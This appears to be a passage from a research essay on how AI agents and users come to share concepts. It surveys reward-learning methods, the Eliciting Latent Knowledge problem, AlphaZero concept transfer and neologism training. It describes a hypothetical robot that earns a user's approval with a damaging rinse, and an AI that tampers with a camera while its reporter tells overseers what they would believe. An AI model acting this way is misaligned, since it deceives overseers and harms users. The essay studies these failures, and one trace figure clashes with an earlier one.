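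She could instead explain that a child should be able to understand the poster from across a hallway. This affects the amount of text, the letter size and the contrast, and it still applies to the designer's next poster.

The client chose a poor correction because she could see the poster but not the interpretation behind it. The fault might have been in the colours, the lettering, the pictures, the amount of text or the idea of the audience. So she changed her request, looked at the result and tried again. For a single poster, this may be quicker than finding the misunderstanding, but it probably isn't for a year's worth.

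### Guiding the arm away from the laptop

If the agent lacks a feature, somebody has to supply it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let the user do this by moving the robot's arm. Suppose the arm carries coffee over the user's laptop, she pushes it away, and none of the robot's features explains the push. The robot then prompts her for feature traces. To give one, she places the arm above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this several times, in different directions and from different heights.

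Each trace provides many comparisons because the feature should weaken all the way along it, so any earlier position should score higher than any later one. A small neural network learns to score positions this way, using the noisy-choice formula so that small errors from an unsteady hand have little effect. The method also treats the feature as equally strong at the start of every trace and equally weak at the end. Ten traces of 39 positions each, which was about the average length, give 7,410 comparisons within traces and 90 between them. Once the network has learned the feature, the robot uses the push it could not explain to work out how much the feature should count.

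An expert taught a real arm six features in this way. With ten traces each, most of the learned features closely matched the intended ones across 10,000 test positions, many of them far from any trace. The most complex feature, which penalised passing between two objects, matched only roughly. Rewards built on feature traces were closer to the true ones than rewards learned from demonstrations of the whole task. This held at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more recorded positions.

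Twelve people then each taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were much better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than the expert's (p = 0.0964), though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. A user who has just stopped a robot may know that something was wrong without being able to say what. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that people might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

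A later paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the approach to robots that start without the relevant features. The person first teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates how to combine them.

### Asking which movements are alike

People who can't name what matters may still recognise it. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three movements of a robot arm and ask which two are most alike. A neural network describes each movement with a short list of numbers, and training reduces this loss:

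loss = max(0, distance within the chosen pair − distance to the third movement + margin)

The loss reaches zero once the two movements the user chose are closer to each other than to the third by at least the margin. The network therefore learns to represent the differences the user notices and leave out those she ignores, such as the exact path of the elbow.

Asking a user which movements are alike is meant to reveal her concepts separately from her values. One user may want the mug far from the laptop in case it spills, while another wants it close by to keep the table clear. Both could give the same answers about which movements are alike, so the robot could learn one representation and use it for both users.

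The method needs many similarity answers. In tests with a simulated seven-joint arm and simulated users, a network trained on 100 answers was no better than an untrained one, but a network trained on 1,000 beat all the alternatives. In a laterz study, ten people each answered 100 questions, and the researchers trained one network on all the answers. It was twice as good as an untrained network at predicting the features that mattered. It also helped the robot learn individual preferences, even those of a person whose answers were not used to train it. But the benefit was much smaller than in simulation. Some people judged the same movements differently from different viewing angles, and some struggled when the movements differed in both features at once.

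Combining the answers was easier here than it would be in a real household, because the researchers had told all ten people about the same two features, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. People who disagree about what counts as fragile would give a shared network conflicting feedback, as the raters with different concepts of "helpful" did.

### Adjusting what a camera picks out

A robot that works from camera images can go wrong because its vision network focuses on the wrong part of the picture. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) adjusted an existing vision network using a simulated person's rankings of three videos at a time. They then rewarded the robot for behavior similar to that in videos the person approved of, using the adjusted network to measure the similarity.

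In one task, a simulated arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. With 150 rankings, it succeeded about 70% of the time, about as often as an arm trained on the true reward. When the researchers used the same rankings to train a network to predict the reward directly, the arm succeeded at most about 10% of the time. That network responded to irrelevant parts of the picture, such as the robot's own arm and the background.

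Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* that success fell to about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. They also tried the method on real robots in three tasks, such as picking up a bag of crisps by its edges so that the crisps stay whole. Twenty human rankings per task were enough to adjust the network, which then generated further rankings itself. This cut the human feedback needed to a fifth, which matters because collecting 200 rankings for a single task had taken them about a day.

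The person in these experiments ranks videos by how much she likes them, so the adjusted network may reflect her values as well as her concepts. If she later decides that speed matters more than keeping the crisps whole, the robot may have to relearn what to look at.

### Explaining the reason in words

A push shows the robot where to move, but a spoken correction can also include the reason. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes a system called FLEX that uses such corrections to edit the robot's list of features. When a user tells the robot not to spill coffee on her laptop, a language model makes up to three changes:

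1. It adds distance to the laptop if no existing feature accounts for the remark, and writes the code that measures it.
2. It broadens the feature from laptops to electronic devices in general, if that seems to be the intention.
3. It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance to a bowl.

Demonstrations then show the robot how much each remaining feature should count. The first change supplies a missing feature and the second joins groups that were too fine. The third could correct a robot that is careful around the top shelf only because the glasses used to stand there.

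Methods that can make only one kind of change do poorly when the problem requires another kind. In simple simulated worlds, where 0 was the worst possible route and 1 the best, a method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the robot needed only a new feature, but 0.59 when the robot had to broaden an existing one. FLEX did better overall than the comparison methods, including in a study where people corrected a robot in their own words.

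The second change depends on the language model's guess about why the user spoke. Most people who protect a laptop from coffee would also protect a phone, so common sense works well in that case. But a remark about the porcelain cup could apply to all porcelain, all crockery or anything breakable, and common sense can't determine whether this user's concern extends to her enamel bowl.

### Alignment games

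*Alignment Games* proposes that users and AI systems hold structured conversations, called alignment games, in which they find a difference between their interpretations, try to repair it and check the result. The framework divides each side's interpretation, or frame, into parts where the two may differ.

| Part of the frame | How client and designer might differ over the poster |
|---|---|
| Attributes | Only the client considers the amount of text |
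| Values | Both consider the lettering, but one wants it rounded and the other bold |
| Relations | Only one expects larger letters to require a new layout |
| Constraints | Only one insists that playful pictures be scientifically accurate |
| Direction | One aims for more novelty, the other for easier reading |
| Importance | Both want novelty and easy reading but rank them differently |
| Wider framing | One thinks of a birthday invitation, the other of a children's museum |

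Either side can then make three types of move. Some change the information available, for example when the client mentions that the poster will hang in a school hallway. Others change how the designer reasons, as when the client asks the designer to imagine a child walking past the poster. The most direct moves change the frame itself, for example by making readability more important than novelty.

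The most helpful step depends on how precisely someone has located the problem. A client who only feels that something is off may learn more by comparing two versions than by asking for a change. Changing the frame directly makes sense once she knows what is wrong, but it can spoil parts that were already right. New lettering, for instance, may not suit the existing spacing or pictures.

Subramonyam and colleagues give an example of a repair using a tool that writes quiz questions. A teacher selects a passage about solar energy, and the tool writes a question about the form in which the energy reaches Earth, which is reasonable but misses what the teacher considers important. The tool then displays the attributes it uses to judge importance, which include how often a name or thing appears, where it appears in the text and how unusual the words are. The teacher deletes those that shouldn't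 matter, such as frequency.

Next, she asks the tool to consider what a student would need to understand to apply energy transfer to a new problem. This brings up missing attributes, such as causes and depth of explanation. She gives causes more weight, and the tool writes a question about how solar energy helps drive the climate. If the repair has worked, the tool's questions about other passages should also focus on causes.

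This exchange is a hypothetical repair that Subramonyam and colleagues worked out from a problem in an earlier evaluation of a quiz tool. They did the same for a program that blends drawings and for a writing assistant. They report no test with users, and acknowledge that the misunderstandings they infer may not have caused the original problems. The framework is useful for describing repairs, but nobody yet knows whether people would find these moves easier or more effective than rewriting a prompt.

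### Keeping a record of what was agreed

A successful repair can be lost if the agent doesn't keep track of it. In the basket game, GPT-5.2 kept adding details to descriptions that had already worked. Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, proposes that a listener keep three lists of pairings between descriptions and objects, one for those it has accepted, one for those still possible, and one for those it has ruled out.

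In an example with four tangrams, the director describes a lady facing right with a diamond head. Two figures fit, so the program puts both pairings on the pending list. Then the director mentions pointy feet, which only one of the two has. The program accepts that pairing and rules out the alternatives. A person could read these lists and challenge a wrong entry, which is much harder with the internal state of a neural network.

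The program searches the web for images that match a description and compares them with the tangrams to decide which figures the description fits. From a single description, it chose the right figure out of 12 in 41.66% of cases, compared with 77% to 80% for people. But about 18% of a sample of the images it found were near copies of the target tangram. After Bingham filtered out suspiciously similar images, accuracy fell to 29.2%, still well above the 8.33% expected by chance.

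These results measure how well the program matches words to pictures, and don't show whether keeping the three lists improves understanding between partners. The program listened to recorded games and could not ask questions. It also cannot withdraw a pairing once it has accepted it. An agent needs the ability to withdraw pairings to take part in repair, and a listener that is wrong more than half the time needs it badly.

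In *Private Etymology*, Ueno (2026) also proposes recording the history of each shared expression, including who proposed its meaning, whether the other side accepted it and how it changed later. In a prototype for the Apple Watch, a language model classifies what happened in the conversation, and ordinary code decides whether the record may change. A proposal by the AI cannot change the record without further evidence. The prototype covers only this check, and Ueno says the design's requirements have not yet been empirically validated.

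Both proposals record what particular expressions mean, but a task concept also needs a record of how it applies to particular cases. The kitchen robot could note that its user has called the porcelain cup fragile and the chopping board sturdy, and that nobody has decided whether the enamel bowl is fragile. It would then know to ask about the bowl next.

### How often language models ask for clarification

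Repair by conversation is difficult if the agent rarely asks questions. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, analysed logs of people talking to language models and to each other. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and 16 times less likely to make a follow-up request. Early failures of understanding also predicted later breakdowns.

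Training may have contributed to this. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), an earlier paper by Shaikh and different colleagues, found that training on people's preferences between answers made models do less of this work. One plausible reason is that a rater comparing two single replies sees the inconvenience of a question but not the better answer it might lead to.

Training can also encourage questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulated how a conversation would continue after each possible reply and rewarded the model for replies that helped in the long run. In a study with 201 people, this raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The simulated users are a possible weakness because they are also models, and models tend to understand other models' descriptions better than people's.

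In *PersonaCUABench*, newer models still ask questions fairly rarely, and most of their questions miss what the user left out. Even a relevant question may not repair a concept, because it may only fill in a missing detail, such as which year the user means. To find out how the user groups things, an agent could ask whether she wants the cup carried slowly because it is porcelain or because it could break.

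### Two repairs in the kitchen

To repair the robot's division of objects into glass and not glass, its user could teach it a new feature, fragility. She can't do this by guiding its arm, because a cup stays equally fragile wherever the arm takes it. But feature traces only require a series of situations in the right order, so she could line up objects from most to least fragile, for example a wine glass, the porcelain cup, the enamel bowl and a steel pan.

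A row of ten objects gives 45 comparisons, far fewer than the 741 in an average trace of the arm, so she might need many rows. She would also have to vary the objects, because if all the fragile ones were small, the robot might learn size instead of fragility. Bobu and colleagues did not test this version of their method, and it could work only if the robot's sensors detected what makes things fragile.

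Her other option is a conversation, which takes a minute or two. The robot explains that it slows down only for glass and asks whether the porcelain cup belongs with the wine glass or the pan. She says it belongs with the wine glass because it would break if it fell. The robot then asks about the enamel bowl, which she wants carried slowly because it chips, and the glass chopping board, which she doesn't need carried slowly.

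Whether her answers change how the robot handles other objects depends on what it can already represent. If it has only its two groups and a list of exceptions, it will handle these three objects properly but rush the porcelain vase. If it is built on a model that already has something like the ordinary concept of fragility, her reasons may be enough to direct it to that concept, so that it slows down for the vase too.

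| | Teaching a feature | Talking about the cup |
|---|---|---|
| What the user does | Arranges many rows of objects | Answers three questions |
| Reach if the robot has only two groups | New objects too, if its sensors register the relevant properties | The three objects they discussed |
| Reach if the robot already has a suitable concept | New objects, for more work than necessary | New objects |
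| Likely error | The robot learns size or colour instead | The robot adopts the usual meaning instead of hers |

The conversation is the better first step because it takes so little effort, and a test with the vase will show whether it was enough. If the robot moves the vase too fast, the user can teach it the feature. She might not need the rows of objects if a system like FLEX can write the new feature from her explanation, provided that the robot's data contain the information the feature requires.

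### When the stated concept is not the one in use

After the conversation, the robot may describe its new rule as "carry things slowly if they would break or chip", but this doesn't prove that the rule controls its movements. Similarly, when the quiz tool's language model lists the attributes behind its question, the list may be plausible but unrelated to how the model wrote the question. Subramonyam and colleagues accept this and treat the displayed frame as a working description that both sides can edit, without assuming that it reveals the model's internal state.

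An inaccurate description can still be useful if the system follows the edited version from then on. The quiz tool's input includes the teacher's changes when it writes the next question, so they can influence that question even if the original list was wrong. But the influence may be superficial. The tool might write a question that mentions causes but only tests whether students remember a name.

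Features are more closely connected to behaviour, because the robot uses them to calculate its reward. But a feature's name can still be misleading. FLEX's language model names a feature and writes its code in separate steps, so code labelled "distance to electronics" might respond only to laptops.

The user can check the repair by testing the agent on separating cases that weren't used to make it. The vase would show whether the robot now includes porcelain, and an acrylic tumbler would show whether it still slows down for anything that looks like glass. The user could also change the stated rule. If the robot behaves the same under both rules, the stated rule isn't controlling its behaviour.

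### What a repair costs

Repairing a mismatch involves finding the difference, describing the change and checking that the other side has understood it. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that current systems leave nearly all of this to the user. Some of the robot studies also require a lot of work from participants. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), each participant answered 50 practice questions and then 100 about each of two features, to teach a robot how much distance to keep from a person and a stove in different situations.

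Whether repairing the mismatch is worthwhile depends on how often it would matter. Suppose that stopping the robot takes the user 15 seconds each time. A two-minute conversation then saves time if it prevents more than eight interruptions, and 20 minutes of arranging objects saves time if it prevents more than 80. Someone who owns one porcelain cup may find it quicker to carry the cup herself. If the user sometimes fails to stop the robot in time, the cost of broken cups is another reason to repair the mismatch.

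A repair can also cause new mistakes. If the robot applies her remark about the cup to all ceramics, it may start carrying a heavy baking stone very slowly. Retesting the robot on a few objects it handled correctly before, such as the steel pans, would catch some of these errors.

### When the user adopts the agent's concept

A conversation can also end with the user changing her concept to match the agent's. The maze player did no harm by adopting his partner's meaning of "row", because the two only needed to agree. But in the kitchen, the user's cups will break if she adopts the wrong concept.

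Ueno cites a 2025 study by Habibi and colleagues in which people discussed the meanings of symbols with a conversational AI. Participants sometimes changed their own interpretation after the AI brought up another social context or association. Some people may accept a system's definition, while others may resist it or feel controlled by it. Subramonyam and colleagues allow for either the user or the system to change its interpretation, and for the two to arrive at one that neither held at first. They also warn that when a system can't show or revise its interpretation, users end up adapting their language until the system does something acceptable.

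Suppose the user stops saying "fragile" because the robot responds well to "glass". If she remembers that "glass" leaves out porcelain, she has only learned how to operate the robot. But if she starts checking her cupboard for glass, she may overlook the porcelain cup herself. The robot would then receive no more corrections about porcelain, and both she and the robot would treat this as evidence that the repair had worked.

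The robot can reduce this risk by asking her to sort a few objects before it reveals its own categories, and by keeping her first answers. If she later sorts the same objects differently, it can show her the change and ask which version she wants. She may have changed her mind for a good reason, such as learning that the enamel bowl is tougher than she thought. A record of who first suggested each distinction would help her tell whether the new version came from her or from the robot.

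## When the agent has concepts the person lacks

If the robot asks its user to sort a few objects before it reveals its own categories, it learns about distinctions she already draws, but this doesn't help with distinctions she has never drawn. Suppose the kitchen robot also washes the glasses, and has learned to tell from the way a glass rings whether it will crack within a year. The user sees all clean, whole glasses as alike. The robot can finish sooner by rinsing hot glasses in cold water, but many of them will then crack within a year. Every evening she finds clean glasses in the cupboard and approves. When one breaks in her hand the following spring, she assumes it was old.

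Her ratings were careful and consistent, and the robot satisfied all of them, yet she would have rejected the cold rinse if she had understood what it did. It usually does little harm when a robot sorts objects into finer groups than its user does, but here she would want some clean glasses treated differently from others and lacks the concept to say so. The code reviewer who overlooked a security vulnerability was better off, because she knew what a vulnerability was and could object when she noticed one.

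### The argument and its premises

Four premises lead from this gap in the user's concepts to behaviour she would reject:

1. The agent's model separates some situations that are alike to the user.
2. Some of those differences would change her judgement if she understood them.
3. Her feedback depends only on differences she can tell apart.
4. The agent can find actions that she approves of now but would reject if she understood them, and such actions sometimes score better on the goal it has learned.

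Given the first three, her feedback cannot show whether the agent aims to earn her approval or to do what she would want if she understood more. An agent that has learned to earn her approval will sometimes do things she would reject with that fuller understanding, and more feedback of the same kind won't correct this.

The second premise is false for many distinctions, since a robot may sort glasses by differences in their ring that don't affect anything she cares about. The third may hold only for a while, because if glasses keep breaking, she may complain, and the robot could connect her complaints with the cold rinse. But she is less likely to complain when the harm is slow, falls on somebody else or looks like bad luck.

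### Translating between two models of the world

The robot could translate what it has detected into concepts the user already has, instead of teaching her its own concept. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early attempt at such a translation, for an agent that replaces its own model with a better one. In the paper's example, the agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows how to apply the goal.

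De Blanc's solution is to match each state in the new model to states in the old one, with probabilities where the match is uncertain:

score of a new state = sum of (probability that it matches an old state × score of that old state)

A program chooses the probabilities so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In one example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, then discovers that there are five. The program matches each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and splits the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The right-hand end keeps its score of 1 and every other position scores 0. If the goal were the second position from the left, the same translation would give the new second position a score of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

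De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method would also preserve the user's blind spot. If her goal covers only how the glasses look each evening, sound and weakened glasses both match her concept "clean glass" and get the same score. The translation helps only if her goal also covers something she recognises, such as whether a glass will break next year.

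In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get an AI system to reveal facts that it knows but people can't observe. In their example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the predicted videos. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI's model must somehow register what happened to the diamond.

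They therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People understand this question even if the theft relies on a fact about transistors that no scientist has discovered. But people can give reliable training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters could both give those answers.

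One, the direct translator, works out the answer from the AI's model, for example by finding the diamond's coordinates and checking whether they lie inside the vault. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree whenever the person is right. If she mislabels a training example, the human simulator scores better because it gives the same wrong answer. Telling the two apart requires cases in which people are fooled, and people cannot label those cases correctly. A kitchen robot with a human simulator would tell its user that the glasses are fine because she would think so.

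Christiano and colleagues consider a series of ways to favour the direct translator and look for a case in which each could fail.

| Proposal | Why it might help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Let a person operate the vault and label her own tricks | She knows about tampering that an observer would miss | A reporter that reasons very well with human concepts catches her tricks, but not those that need other concepts |
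| Use AI to extend human knowledge first | People can label more situations | Training may give the AI knowledge more cheaply than science can give it to people |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Translating a few concepts may be simpler than simulating a person | If the AI's model is very large, the translation may be more complicated |
| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can reuse work the AI has already done | Simulating a person may be quick enough on the training cases |

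They also consider giving people the best available model of the world, whatever concepts it uses. That model might have no counterpart to "diamond", which would leave people with the same problem as de Blanc's agent. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe another strategy, which uses pairs of situations that produce identical videos, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so one could reward reporters whose answers respond to what is really happening. However, a reporter might earn this reward by responding to a hidden difference unrelated to the diamond.

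Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if they can describe a single plausible case where it fails, because they want a method that still works for systems far more capable than people. Their counterexamples show that none of these proposals is guaranteed to work, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

### Do capable learners end up with the same concepts?

The first premise might become false as AI improves. If some ways of dividing up the world are more useful than others, capable learners may all arrive at them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, discuss a version of this view in which larger models trained on more data gradually close the gap with people. They reject it, partly because a machine that surpasses people can do things nobody yet knows how to do.

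Chess offers some of the best evidence for convergence. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts. AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from people, as a language model could, so the game itself probably makes them useful.

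More recent evidence points the other way. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its strong play. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations. But accuracy could also fall because the deeper layers discard information the network no longer needs to choose a move, or store it in a form the tests can't read.

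In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) fed positions from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games into AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent dimensions its internal activity covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 dimensions and the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. They take this as a sign that AlphaZero's play contains concepts that human play lacks. The count can't show whether human play contains concepts that AlphaZero lacks, because a concept the network doesn't represent would not show up in its activity.

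Convergence also wouldn't remove the problem if the agent learned the user's concepts and then others that she lacks. AlphaZero seems to have many human concepts, along with some that people lack. The shared concepts should make translation easier, because the agent can already represent what the user means by "diamond" or "broken". But somebody still has to train it to report what it has detected rather than what she would believe.

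### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues went on to test whether people could learn the concepts they lacked. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, represented by a list of numbers, v. When AlphaZero chooses a plan, it prefers one sequence of moves to others. If z is the network's activity at a given step, a concept that motivates the plan should satisfy

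v · z(chosen sequence) ≥ v · z(rejected sequence)

at every step. Many directions can satisfy this, so the method picks the one whose numbers have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

The researchers used examples of each candidate concept to teach an earlier version of AlphaZero, and kept only the concepts that it didn't already have and could learn. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because these could not be consistently described better using AlphaZero's games than using human games.

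Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

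Together, they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle from the first phase, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn move, then moved it to the same central square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later gain a lasting advantage by giving up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade players normally avoid. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying examples of this concept, and two of four new ones afterward.

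Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. If each concept is one observation, these counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the average gain less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven.

The players may also have improved for reasons other than the particular concepts they were taught. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to expect strange moves from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues think world champions are less prone to the second effect, because they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have helped test these explanations. The researchers made a similar comparison when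 they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of one concept than from random positions. But those examples also improved its play in random positions, so some of what it learned was general. The researchers call the study with grandmasters a proof of concept.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no name for what they learned, which would make it hard to discuss or ask for. In the 2023 talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim gives the example of the Korean word "jeong", which means a non-romantic affection between liking and love that grows only with time. The word makes the concept easy to mention, but a foreigner would have to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it fully.

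Hewitt and colleagues propose that people and AI systems create new words for concepts that one side lacks. The researchers add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays unchanged, so it behaves as before unless someone uses the word. Using a new word also helps people remember that a model's idea of a "good" answer may differ from theirs, which they could overlook if they just used the word "good".

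One new word was meant to give a version of Google's Gemma model a human idea of variety. When Gemma was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, its answers were mostly 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses varied much more.

Another word was meant to show people what Gemma itself counts as good. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they used it to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma later scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. Its answer to a request for a good tiramisu recipe was effusive, while the "not good" version was a refusal. These answers hint at what Gemma's scores favour, but the researchers didn't test whether anyone could learn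 the word and predict which answers Gemma would prefer.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested seven more words and asked the model what each one meant. To check each explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way. The table gives the change as a share of the difference between the model's normal answers and the training examples.

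| What the word was trained to produce | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the words therefore had the intended effect on the model, but the explanations were less reliable as a guide for people. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, or to refuse to engage. This produced answers that scored as very wrong, but a person who read the description would expect gibberish, not a fluent answer containing a false fact. A description can pass this test by having the right effect on one score, even if it misstates the concept.

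Some synonyms had the intended effect on models, though no English speaker would take them that way. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. For example, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave much shorter answers.

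The seven words stood for concepts people already have, so the researchers could check them easily. Another word came closer to a concept that people lack, because it stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the new word, compared with 28% when given examples in the prompt. The researchers verified this by calculating the probabilities, but didn't test whether a person could learn to recognise these answers.

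### Learning to hear a weak glass

According to Kim, chess suits this kind of research because it has clear winners, a rating system and known experts to test. The researchers could mark a grandmaster's answer wrong whenever it differed from AlphaZero's, because AlphaZero's strength was not in doubt. If a user learns from an agent whose judgement she can't check, a rising score may only show that she has come to agree with it.

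The robot could tap pairs of glasses for her, tell her which one in each pair it expects to crack, and then let her predict the outcome for new pairs. She could check her predictions against which glasses actually break, rather than against the robot's opinion. If she learned to hear the difference, her feedback could cover the cold rinse. She would also have to decide how many broken glasses a faster wash is worth. The grandmasters didn't have to make this kind of decision, because they wanted to win both before and after the lessons.

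If the effects of a distinction take thirty years to appear, the user can't test it this way. She might learn to use the agent's word just as the agent does and still not know whether the difference should matter to her. The agent could describe the likely consequences in terms she understands, but she would then have to trust that it was reporting what it had detected and not what she was inclined to believe.
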